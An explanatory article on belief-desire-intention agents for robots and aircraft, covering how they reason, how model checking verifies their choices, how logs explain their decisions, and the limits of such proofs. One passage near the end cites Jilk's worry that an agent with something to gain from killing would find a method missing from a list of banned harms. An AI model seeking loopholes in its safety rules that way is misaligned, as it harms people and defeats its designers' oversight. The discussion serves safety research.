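# Neuro-symbolic agents with explicit beliefs and intentions, and how far formal verification can keep them from harmful choices

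## Agents that separate perception from decision

A neuro-symbolic agent combines artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, with a symbolic program, which works on explicit statements and rules. In one long-running line of research, the networks handle perception, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image, and the symbolic program makes the important decisions. That program is usually a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which chooses actions based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. Researchers have built such agents for robots, road vehicles, unmanned aircraft and satellites.

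The design is attractive because people can inspect it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) define autonomous systems as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it. They point out that engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but often need to know why autonomous software chose as it did. A BDI agent keeps the beliefs, desires and intentions behind its choices in readable form. This also makes it possible to formally verify the choices, which means showing by mathematical or logical means that the system meets a precisely stated requirement. For instance, an engineer can hope to prove that the program in charge of an aircraft never picks a course that it believes to be dangerous. The hard question is how much such a proof is worth when the belief may be false, and the answer depends on how these agents form their beliefs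 and what they do with them.

### Belief, desire and intention

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that a standard account of intentional action leaves out planning. That account treats an intention as just a suitable pairing of a desire and a belief, as when a man raises his arm because he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but intending both would be a mistake in reasoning, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed.

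Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for having intentions instead of working out the best action at each moment. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention raises the problem of how to get to the airport and, together with his other plans, rules out some of the solutions. The afternoon limousine clashes with a meeting with an old friend, which leaves the taxi and the bus. The intention is also stable, in that he does not reconsider Sunday's flight whenever he learns something new. He counts this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. He accepts that, as a result, it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention that one would have dropped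 on thinking again. Bratman (1987) had already worked out the theory at book length.

Philosophers disagree about whether an intention is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes several views, including one inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, on which to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Programmers don't need to settle this dispute, because an intention in a program is a data structure. They took from Bratman his description of what an intention does.

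In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) took the first step from philosophy to software design by sketching an agent with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. A filter discards options incompatible with existing plans before the agent spends effort weighing them, but an override lets sufficiently important options through. The designer has to set the override's sensitivity carefully, because an agent that reconsiders at every surprise gains nothing from having plans, and one that rarely reconsiders will miss things that matter.

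Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, developed the logic and then the working systems. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture*, described the future as a branching tree of possibilities and gave intention the same standing in their logic as belief. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, then argued for the design on engineering grounds, with air traffic control as the example. The wind changes unpredictably, and the system learns about it only from spot readings by some aircraft, so it needs beliefs, a continually updated record of the probable state of the world. Rao and Georgeff avoided the word "knowledge" because a system's built-in assumptions, such as those about the accuracy of its sensors, sometimes fail in practice. The system also needs desires, a record of its objectives. Because the wind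 can shift while the computer is still calculating, it also needs intentions, a record of the course of action it has settled on. Intentions are a compromise between recalculating everything at each change, which would take too long, and running every procedure to the end without reconsidering, which would often miss the objective.

Designers can choose how firmly an agent holds to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, a single-minded agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change accordingly, and an open-minded agent also responds to changes in its desires. Their air traffic system, OASIS, ran in trials at Sydney airport on live radar data, with up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The agent that sequenced arriving aircraft was single-minded. Even if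 the wind changed, it kept to a landing sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time.

In 1996 Rao condensed this style of programming into a language, AgentSpeak, by adapting logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. Fisher and colleagues call AgentSpeak the key ancestor of most later agent languages. They write the agents they verify in one of its descendants, Gwendolen.

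### One turn of the reasoning cycle

The programmer's main work in such a language is writing plans. A plan is a rule with three parts: the event or goal that triggers it, the beliefs that must hold before the agent may use it, and the steps to take. Fisher and colleagues give this one for an agent with the goal of eating (the text after each percent sign is commentary):

```
Goal(eat)                     % what triggers the plan
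  : Belief(has_money),        % conditions for using it
    Belief(not has_food)
 <- Goal(go_to_shop),         % a subgoal, with plans of its own
    Action(buy_food),         % a job for another subsystem
    Goal(go_home),
    Action(eat),
    +Belief(eaten)            % record the result
```

Suppose that an agent with this plan has just acquired the goal. One turn of its cycle goes as follows.

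1. Percepts arrive. A percept is a discrete fact that perception passes to the agent, here that the cupboard is empty. Messages from other agents come in as well.
2. The agent updates its beliefs. It removes `has_food` and keeps `has_money`. To say that the agent "believes" something means only that the statement is in this store.
3. New beliefs, messages and new goals all count as events, and the agent looks for plans whose trigger matches an event. The new goal `eat` matches the plan above, and perhaps another plan for eating at home.
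4. The agent discards the plans whose conditions fail and selects one of the rest. Eating at home requires food, so the shopping plan wins. If several plans remain, their order of priority can settle the matter.
5. The agent adds the plan's steps to an intention, which in Gwendolen is a stack of steps attached to the event that gave rise to them, and executes the step on top.

In this case the top step is itself a goal, `go_to_shop`. Executing it creates a new event, and the agent starts looking for a way to reach the shop while the rest of the eating plan waits on the stack. So a single intention can last many turns of the cycle. In Rao and Georgeff's loop, the agent ends each turn by dropping the goals it has achieved and the intentions it can no longer realise.

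Beliefs in these systems are all or nothing. Rao and Georgeff began with a model that included probabilities and payoffs, then reduced both to yes or no. Their practical system stores only simple facts about the present and cannot store "either A or B". If a camera network gives a 70 per cent probability of an obstacle, something has to turn that into a plain `obstacle`, or into nothing, before the agent can use it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes fixed plans, written before the agent starts, as the norm, though some recent designs use language models to help manage beliefs, goals and intentions.

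### The layers underneath

Fisher and colleagues describe a layered structure that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, with its sensors and motors. Above it, continuous control handles smoothly varying quantities such as speed and angle, using neural networks, classical control systems or both. The symbolic agent sits at the top and makes the discrete choices. Its reasoning cycle is unsuited to tasks like holding an aircraft level in a gusting wind, so the control layer handles those. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself, and the agent intervenes only to choose a different destination or deal with a fault or an unexpected situation.

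*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later keynote paper by Dennis with the same title as the 2013 article, adds some of the other components around the decision-maker: image classifiers, motion planners, schedulers, and monitors that check whether everything still works. The decision-maker rarely receives an exact sensor value. If a choice depends on the battery, another component monitors the charge and reports to the agent only whether it has fallen below a threshold.

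This narrowing makes verification feasible. A robot's possible movements through space are too many to enumerate and may be infinite. The situations a decision-maker can distinguish are discrete, and with a handful of yes-or-no percepts, a computer can check them all. Fisher and colleagues also favour the split because developers find a system easier to debug and analyse when they can identify the part that makes the difficult choices. Neural networks can act autonomously too, but the reasons for their actions are often opaque.

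The alternative is to train one network to do everything. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, traces this idea in driving back to ALVINN, a 1989 system that drove on real roads. Its network took in a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and indicated how sharply to turn through 46 output units. It stored no statement such as "obstacle ahead" and no rule that an engineer could read and correct.

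Such a network has advantages. It is simpler to build, it can adapt to complex surroundings, and it has no hand-made interfaces where information is lost. Kapse illustrates the last point with object detection. A typical detector in a modular system passes on only a box and a label, such as "pedestrian", and loses the rest of the scene, which may include the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A BDI agent is an extreme case, since its percepts contain even less detail. Modular systems also pass errors along. If perception misreads a traffic light, the planner can work correctly and still steer the car into a collision. Kapse also lists the end-to-end network's disadvantages: it needs a lot of data, it handles rare situations poorly, and the causes of its bad decisions are hard to find. Kapse's comparison is a narrative review, and Kapse notes that the field has no standard benchmark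 for comparing the two designs fairly, so the review identifies the trade-offs but does not show how large they are.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) sees growing interest in modular designs and a move away from the single networks that the self-driving industry adopted early on. He is scornful of the hope that reasoning will emerge from ever larger networks, but his stronger argument would hold even if it did. Safety-critical systems have to meet failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than eleven thousand years of continuous running, and he holds that learned components alone cannot at present guarantee this. Separating decision from perception gives engineers a decision component they can prove things about, but it doesn't guarantee the failure rate of the whole system, which still depends on a perception network.

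### Checking every run

Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a system, or of a model of it, to see whether a requirement always holds, whereas testing tries only some of the situations a program might meet. If a run breaks the requirement, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample. AJPF model-checks Gwendolen programs by exploring the executions of the program itself.

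A requirement on whole runs needs a way to talk about time, and temporal logic provides one. The formula □p means that p is always true, and ◇p means that p is true eventually, at some point in the run. To these AJPF adds operators for the contents of the agent:

- B p: the agent believes p
- G p: the agent has p as a goal
- I p: the agent intends p
- A p: the agent does p

With them one can write, about the agent that wants to eat,

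□(A buy_food → B has_money)

or in words: whenever the agent buys food, it believes that it has money. The plan above looks as if it guarantees this, because `has_money` is one of its conditions. It doesn't. As Fisher and colleagues explain the rule, the agent consults the conditions before it sets out, and once it has reached the shop it buys. If a percept on the way removes the belief `has_money`, the purchase is still waiting on the stack. A model checker that allows for such a percept will find the run in which this happens. The stability that Bratman valued in human intentions shows up here as a bug, which the programmer can fix by testing for money again at the shop.

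Dennis gives a still smaller example, and it shows the whole method. A robot's decision-maker has two plans. One tells it to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and the other tells it to follow the path if it believes there is a path. Perception can deliver two percepts, `obstacle` and `path`. The requirement is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop, which one could write as

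□(B obstacle → ◇ A stop)

Two percepts that are each present or absent make four combinations. What the robot does in each depends on which plan has priority:

| Percepts | Plans that apply | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | does nothing | does nothing |
| `obstacle` only | stop | stops | stops |
| `path` only | follow | follows the path | follows the path |
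| `obstacle` and `path` | both | stops | follows the path: requirement broken |

The requirement applies only when there is an obstacle, so it holds trivially in the rows without one. With an obstacle and no path, both versions of the program stop. They behave differently only in the last row, so a tester who tried the obstacle plan and the path plan one at a time would see both work and might well release the wrong program. Dennis reports that the errors the method catches are typically of this kind, where the programmer specified each response properly but overlooked what happens when several events coincide.

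The requirement is weaker than it may sound. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that stops a minute after seeing the obstacle satisfies the formula. AJPF's language cannot express a time limit, so Dennis and her colleagues use a different model checker for that. "Tries to stop" means that the agent sends the command, whether or not the brakes work. "Believes" means that the percept arrived. If the camera network misses an obstacle on the path, the agent receives only `path`, the robot drives on, and the run counts as correct.

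## How explicit beliefs and intentions give reasons for a decision

The beliefs and plans that a model checker explores before release can also help explain an agent's decisions afterwards. When a robot does something odd, a BDI agent can explain why from a log (or trace) of its reasoning. The log lists the percepts that arrived, the beliefs that changed, the plans that events triggered and the actions that followed. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an approach by Harbers and colleagues in which an algorithm goes through such a log on request and selects the beliefs and goals to include in the explanation.

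### Reading the log backwards

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes how a wheeled rover in a nuclear waste store could record the reasons for its decisions. The rover patrols between waypoints, takes a radiation reading at each, keeps a set distance from the steel drums that hold the waste, and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. All information in the system goes through one module, the Central Executive, which contains the BDI agent and a program called the Explainer. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data alongside the beliefs the agent formed from them, and records which plan each event triggered. The article, dated October 2022 and posted to arXiv in June 2026, leaves the implementation to future work.

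In the main example the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B when the agent comes to believe that there is an obstacle in the way. It gives up on B and drives to waypoint C. The article contains no program code, but a log of the episode might look like this:

```
1  goal      next_reading
2  plan      go_to_B      (condition: not obstacle)
3  action    move(B)
4  percept   obstacle
5  belief    +obstacle
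6  plan      go_to_C      (condition: obstacle)
7  action    move(C)
```

The Explainer answers "why did you go to C?" by working back from line 7. The rover moved to C because the agent had adopted the plan `go_to_C`. It adopted that plan because it had the goal of taking its next reading and believed there was an obstacle, and it believed this because it had received a percept.

The answer that Luckcuck and colleagues envisage gives two reasons, that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. The log above supports only the first. A plan that diverts the rover can work without any reference to collisions, and perhaps only the programmer knows why it was written. The Explainer can cite that reason only if someone stores it in the program, for instance as a goal.

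Real programs nest goals inside goals and often have several plans for each, so an explainer needs rules for deciding what counts as a reason. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues based their rules on research into how people explain their own behaviour. People cite beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are preferences for one option over another. The paper's example is an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen's coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. The coffee in Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann, a colleague, has to be in. The shop's coffee is good but expensive.

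Suppose that the agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, it has money for the shop, and Ann is out. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works out the full answer to "why did you get your own card?", which has six factors:

- Desire: it wanted kitchen coffee.
- Beliefs that made the action possible: it had a card of its own, and a staff card was available.
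- A belief that ruled out an alternative: Ann was not in her office.
- Valuings: it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The method infers the valuings from the choice itself, assuming that the agent preferred the option it took to any other that was open. That is reasonable for a program that ranks its options by price or quality, but many programs don't. Jason, a widely used BDI language, checks plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first that applies, and that order may not reflect anyone's preference. *AgentSpeaX*, a later version of the method for Jason by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore reports a valuing only when separate information about preferences is available.

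### Why not the alternative?

Someone who asks why the rover went to C usually expected it to go somewhere else. A contrastive explanation addresses that expected alternative, which researchers call the foil. Winikoff discards every factor that does not help explain why the agent rejected the foil. If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, two of the six factors remain: it had its own card, and it preferred using it. The wish for kitchen coffee is discarded because either card would have worked. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random goal structures and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations. Once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stopped increasing.

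Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, look instead for the moment at which the foil became impossible. Applied to the rover's log, with "why C instead of B?" as the question, their procedure goes like this:

1. Find the plan that produced the actual action. It is `go_to_C`.
2. Search the plan library for plans that contain the foil, `move(B)`. If there are several, take the one whose trigger and conditions most resemble those of the actual plan. Here it is `go_to_B`.
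3. List what the foil's plan requires and the actual plan does not. Both plans serve the goal `next_reading`, so the only difference is the condition `not obstacle`.
4. Go back from the moment when the agent chose `go_to_C` to the last event that made this condition false. That is line 5, where the agent acquired the belief `obstacle`.

The result points to a dated event that an investigator can look up, which is more useful than a list of conditions, but the explanation can still be shallow. One of Davies and Esfandiari's three test cases is a vehicle that turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. The procedure identifies the decisive event as the vehicle dropping its belief that the route went right, which is correct but gives the passenger almost no useful information. The useful fact, a report of heavy traffic, comes earlier in the log, and the procedure adds such earlier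 causes only if the log links a belief change to the plan that made it. The procedure also has a gap when both plans were possible. No condition blocked the foil, so the log has to record how the agent broke the tie.

### Why can't you do this?

A nuclear inspector may want to ask about something the rover has never done. In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, the question is "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum. There is no past decision to look up, so the Explainer instructs the agent to go to X as a dry run. The agent finds the corresponding plan and tests whether it can carry it out. The test fails because, according to the rover's map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow, and the Explainer uses this failed condition to produce the answer.

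An ordinary BDI agent would need some modification for this. The Explainer must be able to identify the plan that matches the question and start the reasoning cycle on demand, without the rover driving off if the plan turns out to be permissible. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that engineers could query each safety rule this way in simulation, before connecting the agent to a real robot.

As a safety check, a dry run is much weaker than model checking. It tests one instruction under one set of beliefs, and an error in those beliefs can make the result wrong. If the map puts a drum in the wrong place, for example, the agent may accept an instruction that it should refuse. A dry run that tests only the conditions for starting a plan would also miss the kind of bug in the shopping plan, where the agent had money when it set out but had lost it by the time it reached the shop.

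### Explanation as a dialogue

All three questions require the person to know what to ask, but an operator often has a mistaken picture of the robot and doesn't know which part of that picture is wrong. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) treats explanation as a search for the mistaken part. Each side has its own version of what happened, including the beliefs, the plans and their order of priority. The dialogue starts with a question about why the agent did or did not do something at a given time. It then traces an action to the plan behind it, a plan to the beliefs that allowed it, and a belief to a percept or an earlier plan.

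In one sample dialogue, a planetary rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a drilling site, and it moves only while it believes that the terrain is safe. It stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it did not make the second move, and the rover asks why it should have. The human cites the plan's three conditions for that move: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the site, and the terrain was safe. The rover accepts the first two, but its log records that it lost the belief in safe terrain at time 15. When the human asks why, the rover replies that it perceived this. They now disagree only about whether the terrain was safe.

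The human and the robot can also disagree about the program. In another example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store, and the human asks why it did not inspect the wall. The human believes that the plan for inspecting walls has priority over the plan for inspecting barrels, but the robot's program ranks them equally, so either choice is legitimate.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends and that, if the two sides differ over an action, some dialogue traces the difference to a plan that one side lacks, to an order of priority or to a percept. The proofs assume that both sides apply the rules of the language without mistakes, but a person may forget a belief or overlook a plan. Dennis and Oren did not test the method on people and instead used a second program to play the human. They report that many of the generated dialogues digressed into apparently redundant questions,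 and that they picked samples that made intuitive sense. Their remedy for the redundant questions is a strategy of questioning only what one disagrees with.

### What people made of the explanations

User studies of BDI explanations are small, and several asked only what people liked. Luckcuck and colleagues cite one by Broekens and colleagues with 30 participants and one by Stange and Kopp with 38. In both, people often preferred explanations that named the goal of an action, though Broekens and colleagues found that for some actions, naming the condition that made them possible helped. Stange and Kopp suspected that their goal-based explanations might have done well because they were longer and more detailed. Taylor and colleagues gave scenarios to 16 people from the nuclear sector and asked what they would want to know. The answers help a designer decide what to log, but the study did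 not test any explanations.

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) surveyed people about explanations built from beliefs, desires and valuings. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings. The survey also produced evidence that single-factor explanations, which some earlier systems gave, are too short.

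Timing matters as well as content. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students and staff from several academic institutions about a kitchen robot. The participants read about unexpected actions, such as going to the dishwasher first when the job is to collect cups from the table. They rated their surprise, stated whether they wanted an explanation, and scored six possible explanations for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point of surprise, also on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The explanations scored as follows:

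| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| the key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| the key facts plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| an extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| an extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| the high-level goal | 1.59 |
| the specific action | 1.53 |

The poor score for goals seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the setting may explain it. Someone who has just told a robot to clear the table already knows its goal and is puzzled by the detour. Wang and colleagues then wrote a program that explains an action only if the user would not expect it to follow the previous one. After explaining, the program adds that pair of actions to its list of what the user expects. They did not measure whether explanations improved trust or understanding.

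Winikoff measured trust in an online experiment with 161 responses, and analysed 104 after excluding participants who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone also compared the full and contrastive versions. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Winikoff suspects that tossing had not occurred to the participants. The contrastive explanation also left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, which they may have wanted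 to know.

Trust in both machines was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. The result on understanding is weak because contrastive explanations did better in only one scenario of six, and participants rated their own understanding, which doesn't show whether they could predict what the machine would do next.

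Winikoff treats both machines as trustworthy, so a rise in trust counts as a success. In a nuclear store, an explanation should also lower the operator's trust when the rover is wrong, but the experiment could not show whether explanations do this.

### Where the explanation stops

A BDI trace gives the actual cause of a choice inside the decision-maker, whereas it is hard to tell whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones. The plan `go_to_C` ran because its condition held, and without the belief `obstacle` it would not have been available. An explainer that works from the log of a real run has no need to invent causes, but it may leave some out. The explainer that Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues built can follow a simple rule, such as one that counts a room with visible debris as dirty. It does not trace rules that involve recursion or negation, and it ignores built-in operations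 whose effects nobody has described.

A true explanation can also be hard to follow. When the same explainer was applied to a small demonstration program in which a cleaning robot picked up a piece of garbage, it returned at least eight factors for that one action. Five were goals with names like `ensure_pick_rec`. Two were the beliefs that there was garbage and that there was no garbage, which are consistent only because each has a time stamp. Dennis and Oren concede that low-level plans are often too fine-grained to understand easily, and that following them may take about as much effort as debugging any other program. Contrastive explanations are shorter because they leave out some true causes. The shorter version suits an operator in a hurry, but an accident investigator will probably want the whole log.

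Even a complete log traces a decision back only as far as the percept. Dennis and Oren's dialogues allow no further questions at that point, because the percept comes from outside the agent. The rover turned away from B because it believed there was an obstacle. That would still be the real reason if the camera network had misclassified a shadow as a fallen drum, and the log would be identical. Luckcuck and colleagues sensibly propose showing the operator an image of the perceived obstacle. The operator could then see that the network was wrong, but not why.

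A missed obstacle is harder to spot because it leaves no entry in the log. In languages such as Jason, the condition `not obstacle` holds whenever the belief `obstacle` is absent from the store, so the agent needs no evidence that the path is clear. If dust covers the camera and the rover drives into a drum, it will explain that it drove on because it did not believe there was an obstacle, which is the same explanation it would give on an empty path.

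## What a proof about an agent's choices can and cannot say

Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose to prove that an agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes will lead to something bad. They leave what actually happens in the world to other kinds of analysis. They accept that a rover whose program has passed every check on its choices can still drive into a drum it failed to see, and can truthfully explain why it did so.

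### Never knowingly choosing harm

Fisher and colleagues write the requirement like this:

B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬I φ

Here φ is anything the agent might try to achieve (such as reaching waypoint B), `bad` is a situation the designers want to avoid, and ¬ means "not". The formula means that if the agent believes achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend φ.

Taken literally, "never" is too strong, because a rover that once believed a corridor was on fire could not plan to use it again, even after learning that the fire was out. A more practical version moves the "always" to the front, □(B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ), so the ban lasts only as long as the belief.

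The formula is also more of a template than direct input for a model checker. Beliefs in Gwendolen are plain facts, so they cannot directly express "this route eventually leads to something bad". The programmer has to supply a belief such as `unsafe(route_b)` and decide when the agent should adopt it. The model checker can then test whether the agent ever intends to take route B while holding that belief.

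Nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. Fisher and colleagues therefore verify only the agent's choices. They give the agent every possible combination of percepts and check what it chooses in each case. A false belief doesn't invalidate the proof, because a false `obstacle` reaches the program in the same form as a true one, and the search has already covered it.

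Their other reason concerns blame. People generally count someone's behaviour as safe if that person considered all the information available and competently made the safest decision they could see. Fisher and colleagues want to judge agents the same way. They call an agent "innocent" if it causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, unlike an agent that knew about the danger and went ahead. They expect the public to care about this difference, which also matters for certification. Engineers who argue that an aircraft is safe usually assume, without checking, that a properly informed pilot will try to keep it safe. With a BDI agent, they can check whether that assumption holds.

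The practical reason seems the stronger of the two. A program of this kind has no malice, but it can have bugs, such as a plan that continues towards a hazard after the agent has recognised it. A proof that rules out such a bug is useful whether or not anyone would call the resulting accident deliberate.

The approach divides a system's correctness into whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Fisher and colleagues verified that a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still abandon a survivor buried under rubble. Combining the verified result with the assumption that the robot's sensors detect every survivor gives a stronger conclusion, that the robot either finds the person or the area really is empty. Somebody has to test that assumption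 separately.

### What ignorance permits

Like the rule about stopping for obstacles, this requirement holds trivially when its condition is false, so an agent with no beliefs about danger meets it whatever it does. The possibilities for a single route are:

| Route in fact | Agent believes it is dangerous | Agent intends to take it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | no | yes | met |
| dangerous | no | yes | met |
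| dangerous | yes | no | met |
| safe | yes | yes | broken |
| dangerous | yes | yes | broken |

Whether the agent meets the requirement does not depend on whether the route is actually safe. In the second row, the agent heads into danger but still meets the requirement, and in the fourth it breaks the requirement although the route is safe.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gives an extreme example of this. A component inside a larger agent has only two possible outputs, one meaning "choose a good action" and the other "choose a bad action". The developers make it always output the first, which they can easily prove. The agent now has provably good intentions, but the code around the component determines what the agent does.

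Jilk accepts that the agents of Fisher and colleagues are not as empty as this, but argues that they have a milder form of the same defect. The proof covers abstract reasoning and leaves out how the system interprets its surroundings and carries out its decisions. Fisher and colleagues would agree with that description, but they and Jilk disagree about how much the remaining guarantee is worth. Jilk calls it an illusion of progress towards safe general AI, but allows that the approach can be useful in a "narrow and regulated domain". A nuclear store or a satellite's orbit reasonably fits that phrase, so the criticism applies less to the systems BDI researchers have built than to any hope of extending the method to general AI.

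A more everyday problem is that an agent can fail to look. A driver who pulls out without checking the mirror doesn't believe that a car is coming, and is still at fault. The human standard that Fisher and colleagues appeal to includes using the available information, but their formula omits this part. A designer can restore some of it by requiring a positive belief:

□(I φ → B safe(φ))

Now the agent may intend only what it believes to be safe, so ignorance blocks an action instead of permitting it. Fisher and colleagues checked rules of both kinds for an unmanned aircraft. If the aircraft believes that something is approaching head-on, it must believe that it is heading to the right. An aircraft whose sensors miss the object satisfies this rule whatever it does. If the aircraft believes that it is taxiing, it must believe that it has clearance, so it should stay where it is if a message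 from the control tower is lost.

Requiring positive beliefs makes an agent more cautious, sometimes too cautious to be useful. These beliefs also have to rest on evidence. If the program derives `safe` merely from the absence of the belief `obstacle`, a dusty camera that misses an obstacle will cause the same accident as before.

The proof also covers only the harms the designers thought to include. If they define `bad` as touching a drum or entering an area of high radiation, a rover that parks across the emergency exit still meets the requirement. Jilk gives the example of the rule "never kill a human" in a system that recognises humans perfectly. The designers could list weapons, poisons and other means of killing, but the list would never be complete. They could instead forbid the system to cause a death, but then they would have to define "cause", which raises difficult questions about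 responsibility and risk.

Jilk adds that an agent with something to gain from killing would find a method missing from the list. This worry is serious for a system that searches for new ways to reach its goals. A BDI agent with fixed plans does no such searching, though it can still stumble into a harm that nobody listed. (Designers can also list the right harms and rank them wrongly, which is a separate problem.)

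Explicit beliefs remove one obstacle to verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. To verify this, a verifier would first need to extract the chatbot's beliefs reliably, which is difficult when the system is a black box. With a BDI agent, the verifier can read them from its belief store. "Harm" is still vague, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone has suffered harm at all.

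### When every option carries some risk

Suppose an unmanned aircraft loses engine power and might hurt someone wherever it lands. If the agent believes that landing at any site will lead to something bad, the requirement rules out every site, and the agent can meet the requirement by intending nothing while the aircraft falls. With all-or-nothing beliefs, the designers have to decide whether a small chance of injury counts as "leads to something bad". If it does, the agent may have no permitted landing site, and if it doesn't, the agent ignores the risk completely.

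Fisher and colleagues name probability as the most important next step. They would like to prove that an agent never picks an option if it believes that another would be less likely to end badly. If P(bad | φ) is the probability that the agent gives to a bad outcome when it pursues φ, it may intend φ only if

P(bad | φ) ≤ P(bad | ψ) for every other option ψ.

They add that bad situations differ in seriousness and that the requirement should reflect this. For example, landing in a field might have a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the aircraft, while landing on a road might have a 1 per cent chance of killing a driver. If only probability mattered, the agent should choose the road. But if a death counts as 1,000 times as bad as a wreck, the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the field and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the road, so the agent should choose the field.

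This is an improvement, but it needs more inputs. Someone has to choose the figure of 1,000. The probabilities have to be roughly right, which depends on how often perception is wrong. The comparison covers only the options the agent considers, so an agent with a poor list of landing sites can pass. If staying in the hangar is an option, an agent that always minimises risk will probably never fly. A usable requirement would need to set an acceptable level of risk or weigh risk against the value of the flight.

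### Limits on checking programs

Some critics make a more basic objection, that no general method for proving agents safe can exist. Their argument starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite. It would loop for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stop otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

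The same difficulty arises with harm. Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program produces a program that does harm only if the original one stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

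Jilk applies the theorem to agents. An agent acts, receives a percept, acts again and so on, and its history is the record of all these actions and percepts. A standard of behaviour divides the possible histories into good and bad. Jilk assumes that the standard excludes something and that an agent with a good history so far can always continue it with a good action. The argument then has three steps:

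1. At least one agent always behaves well, namely one that picks a good action every time.
2. At least one agent sometimes behaves badly, because the standard excludes some histories.
3. Good behaviour is therefore a property that some agents have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no general procedure can test for it.

Jilk's formal definition is slightly too weak for the first step. It lets the choice of a good action depend on a percept that the agent receives only after acting. Requiring an action that is good whatever percept follows would fix this. The conclusion is in any case standard in computer science.

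The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but it does not rule out proving a particular agent safe. Jilk says so explicitly, noting that an agent that never does anything is easy to verify. Designers can therefore reply that they need to verify only their own programs, which they can write with verification in mind. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who advocates formal proof, gives a version of this reply in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). He compares designers to chip makers, who follow design rules that strongly guarantee how a chip will behave.

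A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent with a fixed set of yes-or-no percepts and beliefs, and a limit on how many goals it can hold at once, has finitely many states, so a search through all of them must end. If the agent's program can keep adding new beliefs or goals, the number of states may be unlimited and the search might never end. Designers therefore restrict what the agent can do so that it can be verified.

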